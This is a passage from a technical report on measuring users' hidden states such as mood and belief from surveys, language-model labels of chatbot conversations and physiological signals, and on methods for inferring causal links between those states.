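Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then to place the eleven numbers along a line so that the gaps matched how they had used the scale. Their measure of unevenness is 0 when all gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the whole range. The average was 0.17 in their preferred analysis, while random placement would give about 0.3. In the three-answer example, a middle score of 2.2 corresponds to an unevenness of 0.2, so a reversal there would need slightly more unevenness than the average respondent showed.

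Kaiser and Lepinteur also reran the analyses of 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60 per cent of the results could change sign under some rescaling, but only about 25 per cent could under a plausible one. The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. A platform could therefore often trust a survey to show that a change helped, but not that it helped twice as much as another change.

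An analyst can check this quickly by comparing the feeds at every cut in the scale. The reversal is possible because fewer users of the new feed are at least "pretty happy" (70 per cent against 80) but more are "very happy" (35 against 20). If the new feed did better at both cuts, no rescoring of the three answers could put it behind. The result could still be wrong if people who gave the same answer differed greatly in how happy they were. Kaiser and Lepinteur consider this a minor problem because they found almost identical results when people answered on a continuous scale.

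Survey answers also predict what people do. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) uses decades of annual surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia to compare people's satisfaction in one year with their actions in the next. Less satisfied people were more likely to move house, change jobs, separate from a partner or go into hospital. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of facts such as income, education and family size. The relationship between satisfaction and these events was close to linear.

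This is good evidence that the numbers carry information. The straight line is weaker evidence that the scale is even, meaning that each step on it reflects the same change in feeling, because nobody knows how the chance of leaving a job depends on the feeling. If people report their feelings on an uneven scale and the chance of leaving depends on feeling in the same uneven way, the graph of leaving against reported feeling is still straight.

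#### Different people, different scales

People also differ in how they use a scale. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (Shahout, Peisakhovsky et al., 2023) examines ratings from Piki, a music app whose users must rate each clip before hearing the next. It found that a rating depended more on how generous the user usually was than on how other people rated the song. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studies survey respondents who use only a few prominent values on the scale. Education predicts who does this, which has made the effect of education on life satisfaction look small or even negative.

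One older remedy is the *anchoring vignette*. Respondents rate an invented person's life as well as their own, and the analyst uses the rating of the invented person to interpret the self-rating. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) repeat an objection by the economist Angus Deaton and others that respondents may not be rating the same person, since they may differ in empathy or fill in missing details from their own lives.

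Benjamin and colleagues add *calibration questions* that don't require empathy, such as how dark a grey circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. They model each person's scale as a stretched and shifted version of the average respondent's. If the average respondent rates two circles 30 and 70, and one user rates them 20 and 80, her ratings are 1.5 times the average respondent's, minus 25. If she rates her mood at 80, an average respondent in the same mood would rate it (80 + 25) / 1.5 = 70.

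Such corrections are noisy and biased for individuals when there are only a few calibration questions, so Benjamin and colleagues correct group averages and variances instead. In a sample of 3,358 online workers, the adjustment barely changed how life satisfaction varied with demographic traits, but it changed several results for anxiety. Combined with a correction for random error, it cut the estimated variance of well-being by more than half. The adjustment also strengthened the link between people's height in objective units and their rating of their own height from 0 to 100, as expected if it removes real differences in how people use the scale.

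The method assumes that people all see the circles the same way, and that each person uses the scale the same way for moods as for circles. Kaiser (2026) lists both assumptions in *Some comments on Benjamin et al* and asks whether the results hold across cultures.

Differences in how people rate matter most when the video app compares groups it did not assign at random, such as old and young users. In a randomised test, both groups have about the same mix of generous and strict raters, so the comparison is fair as long as the feed does not change how people rate.

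### When the app changes the answer

Piki's users had to rate every clip, so the app had almost no non-response, but its interface still affected the ratings. Shahout and colleagues report a trial that randomly assigned users to wait 3, 6 or 9 seconds before the "like" button unlocked. "Dislike" always unlocked after 3 seconds and "super-like" after 12. Longer waits reduced the share of likes. Many of the lost likes became super-likes, apparently because people who had already waited nine seconds were willing to wait three more. Users who waited also heard more of each song, which may have changed some opinions, but differences in like rates between these versions would mostly reflect the timer.

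Flattery is harder to detect because it may really please people. Suppose that the app starts complimenting users on their taste just before asking for a rating. A higher rating could mean that the user enjoyed the evening more, or that she is returning the compliment, the ambiguity that the earlier survey example worked through in numbers. Suppose the developers randomise the compliments as well as when and where they ask, and find these average ratings:

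| Question | Without compliments | With compliments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the app, at once | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| In the app, next day | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| From an outside survey firm, next day | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

Delay alone removes little of the effect. Moving the question outside the app removes most of the rest, which suggests that users were being polite to the app. Without the delayed question in the app, the developers could compare only the first and last rows, and they couldn't distinguish politeness from a real lift in mood that faded overnight. They also need similar response rates in all six groups, since users who like compliments may be more willing to answer the app than a survey firm.

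Delay is most useful for questions about belief, since a user's belief about crime in the city should remain after the app's cheerful question screen is gone. It is least useful for questions about mood, since a good mood may have passed by the next day, leaving the user to answer from memory.

Randomising the wording of a survey question shows how much the wording affects ratings. If the app randomly asks half the users "Enjoying your feed?" and the other half "How was the last video?", any difference in ratings beyond chance comes from the wording. The developers can also randomise the wording within each feed. If the new feed gets higher ratings only when users are asked "Enjoying your feed?", the developers should not take those ratings as evidence that users enjoy it more.

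Repeating questions can also change the answers. Users may learn which answer closes the survey fastest, or they may answer strategically. Zou and colleagues cite studies in which people click, like or hide things to steer an algorithm, even when the action does not match their interests. The app can detect the effects of repetition by randomising how often it asks and comparing the answers of people on their first survey with those of people on their tenth. Users have less reason to answer strategically if the survey does not affect recommendations and they believe that it doesn't.

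Asking users for feedback can also affect them, for example by annoying them. Researchers can't measure this effect by comparing respondents, because the app has asked all of them. *When a voice assistant asks for feedback* describes a controlled test with a comparison group of customers who were not asked. A test like this needs an outcome that the logs contain for both groups, such as later use.

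Calibration questions are another way to check whether a new feed has changed how people use the rating scale. If users with the new feed rate the same grey circle higher than users with the old one, it has, and their mood ratings need the same correction. This check would miss a change that affects only how people rate the app. After months of flattery from the app, a user may rate circles exactly as before but still overrate her evenings in the app, even when an outside survey firm asks a day later.

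## Adding dialogue text and physiological signals

Few users answer surveys, and those who do answer only occasionally. But people write messages whenever they use an assistant, and a watch can record heart rate every second without interrupting its wearer. An analyst can add both kinds of data to the measurement model as additional indicators. How much each indicator helps depends on which state it responds to, how large its error is, and whether that error is independent of the errors in the other indicators.

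### How software labels a message

The usual method is to ask a language model a question about the text. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 such classifiers for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Each is a short prompt that contains a question, the passage to judge and often examples of telltale phrases. The model answers yes, no or unsure. One question is whether the user attributes human qualities to the chatbot, and the answer is a label for belief. Others are whether she is looking for company and whether she is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable.

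The classifiers run in two stages. Five check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 check single messages or exchanges for narrower signs, and each runs only if a related first-stage classifier has returned a yes. Otherwise the software records a no. This saves computing time, but it makes the labels statistically dependent. If the first stage passed a random tenth of conversations, and two narrower signs each appeared independently in a fifth of those, each sign would appear in 2 per cent of all conversations. Both would appear together in 0.4 per cent, ten times as often as two unrelated signs would. An analyst who treated them as separate indicators would mistake a correlation created by the filter for evidence of a hidden state.

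Longer conversations are also more likely to be marked wrongly. When the classifiers run on single messages, one positive message is enough to mark the whole conversation. A classifier that wrongly marks 1 per cent of messages will wrongly mark 5 per cent of conversations with five messages and 63 per cent of those with a hundred. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and report a separate analysis adjusted for length. The adjustment matters because one of their main findings is that heavy users' conversations contain more emotional cues.

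### The ChatGPT studies

Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on more than 3 million real conversations in ChatGPT's voice mode. They compared randomly chosen users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. They also collected 4,076 answers to a pop-up survey, and could compare the labels with the answers for about 400 power users who mostly spoke English. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had a larger share of conversations with signs of affection, support-seeking and similar behavior. These group averages can differ clearly even if the labels are a poor guide to any one person.

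The project also included a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to a daily personal topic, a daily impersonal topic or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

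The labels matched some of these questionnaires better than others. Participants who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations, and those who socialised more showed fewer. Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for dependence or problematic use, although two of the first-stage classifiers target them. There may have been too little dependence to detect, since the average score after one week was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. It is also possible that people who depend on a chatbot don't write about it.

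Participants assigned personal topics triggered the classifiers more often than the others, because the assignment put emotional words into their conversations regardless of how it affected them. Yet after adjustment for time spent, they reported slightly less dependence and problematic use than participants who chose their own topics. A company that judged dependence by counting emotional messages would have ranked these two conditions in the wrong order.

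These results also have weaknesses. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, and random assignment does not protect against differences in who drops out. Every participant used a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness could have been seasonal. Participants who used the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to use it, and those who socialised less at the start tended to use it more.

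### How the assistant shapes the user's words

In the user model at the start of this report, messages depend only on belief and mood. For conversations with an assistant, the graph also needs an arrow from the assistant's reply to the user's next message, because a user may answer a warm reply warmly out of politeness, with no change in mood.

The trial provides some evidence for this arrow because the researchers randomised the chatbot's manner. Users disclosed more information and thoughts to the engaging voice than to the neutral one, but about the same amount of feeling. In text conversations, chatbot and user disclosed similar amounts about themselves, which Fang and colleagues interpret as mirroring. The similarity alone doesn't show who mirrored whom, and a language model scored both sides' disclosure.

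An analyst comparing two versions of an assistant therefore can't treat a rise in cheerful messages as a rise in mood. In the two-proxy method for hidden mediators, messages can only serve as the proxy that the system's action is allowed to affect directly. The analyst also has to decide how much of the conversation to give the labelling model. Including the assistant's side helps the model interpret a reply like "the second one", but the model may also attribute the assistant's warmth to the user.

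### What people feel and what they show

Even a perfect reader of messages would learn only what the user expressed. Many training datasets have the same limit, because strangers supplied the emotion labels after reading or listening. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested models trained on strangers' labels against speakers' own ratings. They measured agreement with the *concordance correlation coefficient*:

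2*r*σ_xσ_y / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

Here *r* is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ratings, and the μs and σs are their means and standard deviations. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Unlike *r*, it falls if one set of ratings is consistently higher or less spread out than the other.

One dataset contained 273 spoken monologues, and the speakers rated their own feelings immediately after speaking. The table shows how closely two models, one given the audio and the other a transcript, agreed with those ratings.

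| What the model predicted | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Calm or excited, from voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Negative or positive, from text | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The voice model had learned to detect who sounded excited, which was almost unrelated to who felt excited. The human observers' ratings of excitement also did not agree at all with the speakers' own, though their ratings of pleasantness agreed moderately, at about 0.3.

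In another dataset, speakers and observers agreed much better, at 0.56 for excitement and 0.78 for pleasantness. Those speakers were acting, and they rated themselves later while watching the recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay explains much of the difference. A person watching her own recording can see what an observer sees, and she may rate that instead of what she remembers feeling. To check labels of felt emotion, an app should therefore ask users how they feel before they reread the conversation.

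Text predicted speakers' emotions much better when the topic mattered to them. For the monologues with the highest estimated personal significance, a language model's agreement on pleasantness reached 0.8, compared with almost zero for the least significant. However, the same model had estimated the significance, and it may have given high scores to monologues whose emotion was easy for it to identify. Two separately trained text models did about as well on the most significant monologues, which makes the finding more credible. An assistant's logs would then reveal more about how a user feels when she discusses her divorce than when she asks for a recipe.

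### Comparing labels with users' own accounts

Several papers from 2026 compare language models' inferences with what users reported about themselves. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's next message reveals dissatisfaction with the assistant's last answer. It used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8 per cent followed a marked answer.

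Each method ranked the messages by how dissatisfied the user seemed. The score is roughly the percentage of flagged messages that were flagged correctly, averaged over all possible cut-offs. A random ranking scores about 17.8, GPT-5.1 scored 26, and a small model trained on these conversations scored 33. When GPT-5.1 was also given the assistant's answer, its score fell to 20. Saito and colleagues suggest that it misclassified ordinary changes of topic as dissatisfaction.

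The small model scored almost as well, 32, when it read only the assistant's answer and nothing the user wrote afterwards, so the kind of answer predicted disappointment about as well as the user's response did. Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some methods, and raised the score of one that looks for unusual messages from 20 to 33. For example, if a user asks for an Instagram profile for a watch shop and then writes only "SHORTER", the change between the messages is more informative than the second message alone. But each test set contained only about 44 dissatisfied messages, and with 12 methods and four kinds of input, some high scores could be luck. The data also omit users who were so dissatisfied that they closed the window instead of replying.

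In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), more context was not enough for four language models to predict which outputs of a personalised research report tool a user disliked. The models saw the same papers, actions and highlights as the user, along with six worked examples. The test included two liked outputs for every disliked one, and none of the models did better than always guessing "liked", which would be right two thirds of the time.

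*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested finer distinctions between emotions. Eleven people held 200 conversations with language models and tagged their own emotions turn by turn from a list of 20 words. Eleven models then tried to predict the tags. Their *F1 scores*, which combine the share of predicted tags that are correct with the share of true tags found, were between 0.11 and 0.14 out of 1. This scoring is harsh, since predicting "nervous" when the person chose "jittery" counts as an error, but even with partial credit for similar emotions the scores were only 0.23 to 0.28. All eleven models were better at judging what the assistant had done than what the user had wanted it to do.

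Emotions are easier to infer on broad scales than as exact words. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional support companion for 14 days. In 1,093 sessions, participants described something that had happened, and a language model estimated the pleasantness of their feelings, their arousal and their sense of control. Its estimates corresponded more closely to participants' own ratings for pleasantness and control than for arousal, on which El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no agreement.

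The size of the error had little to do with whether participants felt understood. They felt understood when the companion asked about their situation and acknowledged their feelings, which it could do without an accurate estimate. To check an assistant's inferences, its designers therefore need to ask the user what she felt before she sees the assistant's guess, because her answer to "Did I understand you?" wouldn't show whether the guess was accurate.

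### Why two labels of one message are not two indicators

A single label contains a lot of error, so developers may want a second language model to label the same messages. Suppose the video app's developers want to measure how tense users feel during an evening's feed. They have a survey answer with a loading of 0.6 on tension, and labels from two language models with loadings of 0.5 each. If all the errors were independent, each label would correlate with the survey answer at 0.30, and the labels would correlate with each other at 0.25.

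But both models read the same words. If a tense user hides it behind a joke, both labels will probably be too low. Suppose that such shared errors raise the correlation between the labels to 0.75. The three-indicator formula then gives these results:

| Indicator | True loading | Estimated loading |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| First label | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Second label | 0.50 | 0.87 |

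The analyst would conclude that the labels are excellent and the survey is poor, although the survey is the best of the three. As in the earlier example with clicks and watch time, the model would fit perfectly, so she could not detect the mistake from its fit.

Adding more language models does not help much either, because averaging their labels removes only the errors that differ between models. With the shared errors above, the average of a hundred labels would correlate with tension at only 0.58, compared with 0.99 if the errors were independent.

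Language models also share biases that do not come from the user's words. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), five language models rated people's encounters with a robot, and all five overestimated how satisfied, interested and comfortable the people were. GPT-3.5's satisfaction ratings averaged 4.02 out of 5, while the people's own ratings averaged 3.29. GPT-3.5's ratings also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.40 compared with 1.12 for the people's. Even if the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.5, their concordance coefficient would have been only 0.23.

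As with survey answers, biases that differ between people matter most when comparing groups that the app did not assign at random. All eleven models in *AttuneBench* were worse at tracking the emotions of participants who reported a mental health diagnosis, with an average partial-credit score of 0.20, compared with 0.31 for the others. Only five participants reported a diagnosis, so the gap may reflect a few individuals more than diagnoses in general. Still, the models tended to fail on the same people, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

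### What the sensors record

Physiological and phone data come from a different source, so their errors may be more likely to differ too. But each signal responds to many things besides emotion.

| Signal | What it records | Other reasons for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Nerve signals that speed or slow the heart | Exercise, coffee, standing up |
| Skin conductance | Activity of the sweat glands | Heat, movement, a loose sensor |
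| Facial movement | Muscle movements that a camera can see | Talking, politeness, concentration |
| Phone data | Movement, location and screen use | A new job, a holiday, a flat battery |

Skin conductance changes within seconds, while phone data are usually informative only over days. Phone data also record behaviour, as clicks do, so they have the same inversion problem. A user who stays at home all weekend may be depressed or may have a new baby.

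Researchers once hoped that each emotion would have its own bodily pattern, an idea that *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls the "fingerprints hypothesis". If it held, software could identify fear from measurements of the heart and skin. Siegel and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018) by pooling 202 laboratory studies. Inducing an emotion changed many bodily measures on average, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses also varied considerably within each emotion. Barrett and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). How people express anger or fear varies with culture and situation, and the same facial movements can accompany several emotions.

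Defenders of the fingerprint hypothesis attribute this variation to other causes. People control their reactions and follow social rules about what to show, sensors are noisy, and experimenters can't produce intense emotions in a laboratory. A milder version of the hypothesis requires only that each emotion have a typical pattern, which any one instance may match loosely. The point about intensity is fair, since ethics boards won't let researchers terrify people. But an evening of videos seldom produces intense emotion either, so a video app could seldom use fingerprints that appear only when emotions are intense.

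Researchers have a similar dispute about the brain. According to *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, one pooled analysis found that every area activated by one basic emotion was also activated by at least one other. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* accepts that no single region is necessary or sufficient for fear or disgust, but looks for patterns across many regions that might still identify an emotion. By the same reasoning, a combination of heart, skin and facial signals could in principle distinguish emotions that no single signal can.

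Successful classifiers are weaker evidence for such patterns than they seem. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* points out that researchers start with categories such as anger and fear, then choose films or music that they expect to produce clear, typical cases. A classifier trained on the results may learn to distinguish those cases very well even if emotions in everyday life don't divide into the same categories.

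Rare states are also hard to infer because the signals they produce often appear in common states too. Suppose a user is frightened 5 per cent of the time, and her heart rate jumps in 60 per cent of those moments and 20 per cent of all others. When it jumps, the probability that she is frightened is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.19), or about 14 per cent. If each jump triggered a notification that she seems frightened, it would be wrong about six times out of seven.

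### Training on self-reports

To train a model to infer mood from heart rate, developers need examples labeled with the correct mood. No ground truth for mood exists, so they usually use self-reports as labels, and the model also learns the errors in those reports.

Suppose half of the app's users are old and half are young, and everyone is in a good mood on half their evenings. The two groups use the survey differently, so older users report a good mood on 70 per cent of evenings and younger users on 50 per cent. Older users also have slower heart rates, whatever their mood. A model trained on the reports will predict a good mood with probability 0.7 from a slow heart rate and 0.5 from a fast one. These probabilities match how often each group reports a good mood, but they contain no information about actual mood. The model would still look accurate when tested on further reports, because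 those reports have the same bias.

Training on observers' labels avoids the user's reporting habits but introduces the observers' errors. The voice model in the earlier table learned from such labels and failed to predict what speakers felt. El-Tawil and colleagues also trained it further on self-reports from the acted recordings, but this made it worse on the unacted monologues, where its agreement with speakers' own reports of pleasantness fell from 0.26 to 0.04.

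The choice of test data can hide failures like this. Suppose half the users report a low mood on 90 per cent of days and the other half on 10 per cent. A model that identifies each user from their home location and predicts their usual answer will be right 90 per cent of the time without detecting any change in mood, but it will be right only half the time for people who were not in the training data. Developers who want the model to work for new users therefore have to test it on people whose data was not used in training. For existing users, they have to test it on later weeks and compare it with a baseline that repeats each person's usual answer, which in this example is already right 90 per cent of the time.

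### Where a sensor can help

A sensor is more useful as a separate indicator than as a predictor of survey answers. In the tension example, suppose the developers replace the second language model with skin conductance, which has a loading of 0.4 and an error of its own. The survey then correlates with the remaining label at 0.30 and with skin conductance at 0.24, and the label correlates with skin conductance at 0.20. The formula gives the survey a loading of √(0.30 × 0.24 / 0.20), or 0.6, which is correct. Skin conductance is the weakest of the four indicators, but it corrects the estimate because its errors don't depend on the user's choice of words.

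That independence is plausible because politeness can change a rating or a message without changing skin conductance. But it can fail, for example when a user dictates messages while running. Running raises her skin conductance, and a language model may also classify her clipped sentences as tense. The developers can reduce this problem by discarding data from periods when the watch detects exercise.

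The sensor also has to respond to the state that the other indicators measure. Sweat glands become more active during both a frightening crime report and the last minute of a close football match, so skin conductance may have a loading near zero on how pleasant an evening is. It would then be no use as a third indicator of pleasantness. Skin conductance is better suited to arousal, which is also the state on which language models did worst. But the results for voice suggest caution in naming that state, since people can sound excited without feeling it. The analyst should call it bodily arousal unless users' own ratings of how tense they felt rise and fall with it.

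Continuous physiological recording can also show when a user's response changed. A survey at the end of the evening gives one answer for the whole feed, but a recording can show that skin conductance jumped during the third video and stayed high through the two comedies that followed. If the app has assigned the order of videos at random, its developers can estimate each video's effect on the body without asking users anything. A flattering prompt before the survey couldn't distort that estimate, but the estimate wouldn't show whether users enjoyed the experience.

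Dialogue text and physiological signals raise greater concerns about consent than clicks do. Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about, and opt in to, any experiment on their emotional well-being. In their analysis of live conversations, no human read the messages, and the system kept only the labels, attached to internal user identifiers. This protects what users wrote, but a stored label for loneliness is itself sensitive and may be wrong. Quan and colleagues recommend letting users inspect and correct what a companion remembers about them. Users have less control over physiological signals, such as sweating, than over what they write. People who agree to share these signals with a video app are unlikely to be typical, so the loadings estimated from their data may not hold for everyone else.

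## Learning which hidden state causes which

Suppose the video app can measure experience and mood well, each scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. An enjoyable evening may put people in a good mood, or people in a good mood may enjoy whatever they watch. The first explanation gives mood = 0.5 × experience + noise, and the second gives experience = 0.5 × mood + noise. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, if both variables follow bell curves, the two equations have the same coefficient, explain the same share of the variance and make the data equally probable.

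The accounts predict different results if the app intervenes. Suppose the app fixes videos that stutter, which raises experience by one unit, and the repair can affect mood only through experience.

| Account | Correlation | Rise in mood after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Experience affects mood | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mood affects experience | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each affects the other equally | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| A bad day lowers both | 0.5 | 0 |

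In practice the app has only indicators of the two states, so an analyst has to work out which indicators belong to which state before asking how the states affect each other.

### Grouping the indicators

With a fourth indicator, the analyst can test whether a single state links them all. If it does, and its effects are linear, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. The analyst can split the four into two pairs and multiply the two correlations. She gets the product of all four loadings however she pairs them:

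ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ = ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ = ρ₁₄ρ₂₃

Statisticians call these equalities the *tetrad constraint*. Suppose clicks, watch time and likes have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, as in the earlier example, and comments have a loading of 0.4. The last column includes the direct link between clicks and watch time from that example, which raises their correlation by 0.20.

| Pairing | One shared state | With the direct link |
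|---|---|---|
| Clicks and watch time; likes and comments | 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.096 | 0.68 × 0.20 = 0.136 |
| Clicks and likes; watch time and comments | 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Clicks and comments; watch time and likes | 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096 | 0.096 |

The direct link breaks the equality, so the analyst can detect a problem she would have missed with only three indicators. But she can't yet tell whether the problem is an extra link or an extra state. The same correlations would arise if clicks and watch time measured one state, likes and comments measured another, and the two states correlated at 0.84. *Measuring Latent Causal Structure* (2010) describes this ambiguity.

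Passing the test is not conclusive either. Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables*, note that the equalities also hold when three indicators measure one state and the fourth measures another. Their algorithm therefore compares groups of three. Suppose the analyst has three indicators of experience and three of mood, the two states correlate at 0.5, and the analyst picks two indicators from each group. Every correlation between the groups then contains an extra factor of 0.5, so the product of the two within-group correlations is four times as large as the product for either of the other two pairings. If the states correlated at 0.95, the ratio would be only 1.11, and the algorithm would need much more data to separate them.

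The algorithm finds the number of states itself and assumes nothing about how they affect each other. But it requires at least three *pure* indicators for each state, meaning indicators that depend on that state alone and have no other links. The app's logs contain none, since clicks, ratings and messages each depend on two states. Survey questions written for one state at a time are better candidates, and Silva and colleagues applied their method to a questionnaire on student anxiety. But if some users answer every question generously, that habit links the answers to each other, and the questions are then not pure indicators.

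The standard equalities also require each indicator's average to change linearly with the state, as *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) explains. Watch time breaks this rule because it can't exceed the length of the video. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) allows curved relationships by replacing the test on covariances with one on second derivatives, but its full procedure still needs pure indicators. Logs also mix different types of data, such as counts and yes-or-no answers, a problem that *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types* (2020) addresses.

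### Searching for independences

Once the indicators are grouped, the analyst can estimate the correlations between the hidden states. The oldest way to learn causal links from these correlations is to look for pairs of states that become independent once she accounts for a third. Ni (2026) reviews these methods in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*. The best known, the PC algorithm, starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any pair that becomes independent in this way.

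Two states give the algorithm nothing to work with, so suppose the analyst adds belief. Users who think the city is dangerous find crime videos more absorbing, and belief correlates at 0.6 with experience and 0.3 with mood. Since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, belief and mood are independent given experience, and the algorithm removes the link between them. Three graphs remain:

- belief affects experience, which affects mood;
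- mood affects experience, which affects belief;
- experience affects both belief and mood.

Changing a user's belief by one unit would change her mood by 0.3 in the first graph and would not change it in the others. The algorithm can't distinguish between these graphs, so it returns the whole class. It can determine the direction of causation only when two states are unrelated to each other but both related to a third, which must then be their common effect.

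The method assumes that effects never cancel out, a condition called *faithfulness*. Suppose that belief affects experience and experience affects mood, as in the first graph, but that worry also lowers mood directly by 0.3. Belief and mood are then uncorrelated. The algorithm will conclude that both cause experience, and so get the arrow between experience and mood backwards. With limited data, near-cancellation can cause the same mistake. Ni cites work by Uhler and colleagues showing that near-cancellation can occur across a substantial part of the possible parameter values.

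In the app's own graph, belief, experience and mood are all directly linked, so there is no independence between them to find, and all six possible orders fit the data. The PC algorithm also assumes that the states have no hidden common cause, such as a burglary next door. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden causes and marks which arrow ends it cannot determine.

Skipping the grouping step creates false links. Suppose the analyst uses a single survey answer with a loading of 0.7 in place of experience. In the three-graph example, belief and mood still correlate at 0.18 after she adjusts for that answer, because the answer captures only part of experience. The algorithm would then report a direct link between belief and mood.

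*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) claims a stronger result for states with a few distinct levels. If each indicator depends on few states, and under further conditions that it calls mild, one dataset almost always determines both the states and their causal graph, except for the states' names. Any table of how often two yes-or-no states occur together is compatible with an arrow in either direction, so the result must depend heavily on those conditions.

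### Using the shape of the noise

If the noise does not follow a bell curve, it can reveal the direction between just two states. Suppose that experience is equally likely to be 1 or −1, that other influences on mood are equally likely to add or subtract 0.87, and that experience affects mood. Four cases are equally common:

| Experience | Mood | Mood − 0.5 × experience | Experience − 0.5 × mood |
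|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.87 | −1.18 |
| 1 | −0.37 | −0.87 | 1.18 |
| −1 | −1.37 | −0.87 | −0.32 |

The third column shows what remains of mood after the analyst subtracts the effect of experience. The remainder is equally likely to be 0.87 or −0.87 whatever the experience was, as it should be if it comes from unrelated influences. The last column shows what remains of experience if the analyst assumes instead that mood causes experience. These values are uncorrelated with mood, but they are small when mood is extreme and large when it is moderate, so the analyst can reject that direction. If the variables followed bell curves, the remainder would be independent of the assumed cause in both directions.

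This is the idea behind LiNGAM, the *linear non-Gaussian acyclic model*. It recovers a single graph if effects are linear, noise is independent and non-Gaussian, and there are no loops or hidden common causes. Ni warns that nearly Gaussian noise provides little information in practice, and that measurement error and hidden causes add components that the basic method cannot handle. A later extension, based on "generalized independent noise", applies the same reasoning to groups of indicators and can recover links between hidden states.

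No extension removes the problem of mood's unknown scale. Stretching one end of the scale changes the shape of the noise and turns a straight-line effect into a curve. An analyst who finds on one scale that experience affects mood may find on another that mood affects experience, or that neither direction is acceptable. Another approach, by Peters and Bühlmann, works with bell-curve noise but assumes that the noise has the same variance for every variable. Ni notes that changing a variable's units can break this assumption. The analyst chooses the units of a hidden state, so for hidden states the assumption has no clear meaning.

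### Using time order

A user's mood at ten o'clock can't affect her experience of a video at nine. Time order therefore rules out half the possible causal arrows, but it doesn't show which of the rest exist. Suppose that mood at eight affects experience at nine by 0.5 and persists until ten with a strength of 0.8. Experience at nine then correlates with mood at ten at 0.4, even if the experience has no effect on mood. The analyst has to adjust for mood at eight, and if that mood is measured with error, part of the false effect will remain.

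She also has to measure often enough. If experience and mood affect each other several times in an evening, a daily survey records only the end result. Ni shows that processes with quite different timing can settle into the same distribution, so she can't work out the sequence from the surveys. The third account in the opening table describes this kind of loop between experience and mood.

Non-Gaussian noise can help, but it leaves more than one candidate model. If two states each affect the other with strength 0.27, a model with strengths of 3.7 fits equally well. The analyst can reject the second model because its loop would amplify every small change without limit. When several loops share a state, rejecting models on these grounds no longer leaves just one.

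### Using changes across experiments

Experiments can reveal causal links by changing how much a state varies. Suppose the app randomly varies how smoothly videos play, which raises the variance of experience from 1 to 2.

| | Before | If experience affects mood | If mood affects experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of experience | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Covariance of experience and mood | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
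| Variance of mood | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

If experience affects mood, the covariance rises by 0.5 for each unit of added variance, which is the size of the effect. Bad days may have produced part of the original covariance, but they contribute equally before and after, so subtracting the old covariance from the new one removes their contribution. BACKSHIFT, a method by Rothenhäusler and colleagues that Ni describes, uses this principle. With enough different experiments, it recovers a single graph even if the analyst doesn't know which states each experiment changed.

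The method assumes that the experiments change the states separately, without altering how the states affect each other or how hidden causes affect them. If stuttering also annoys people, directly shifting mood by 0.3 for each unit it changes experience, the ratio will be 0.8, which overestimates the effect of experience on mood. Changing the feed is worse because it affects both belief and experience at once.

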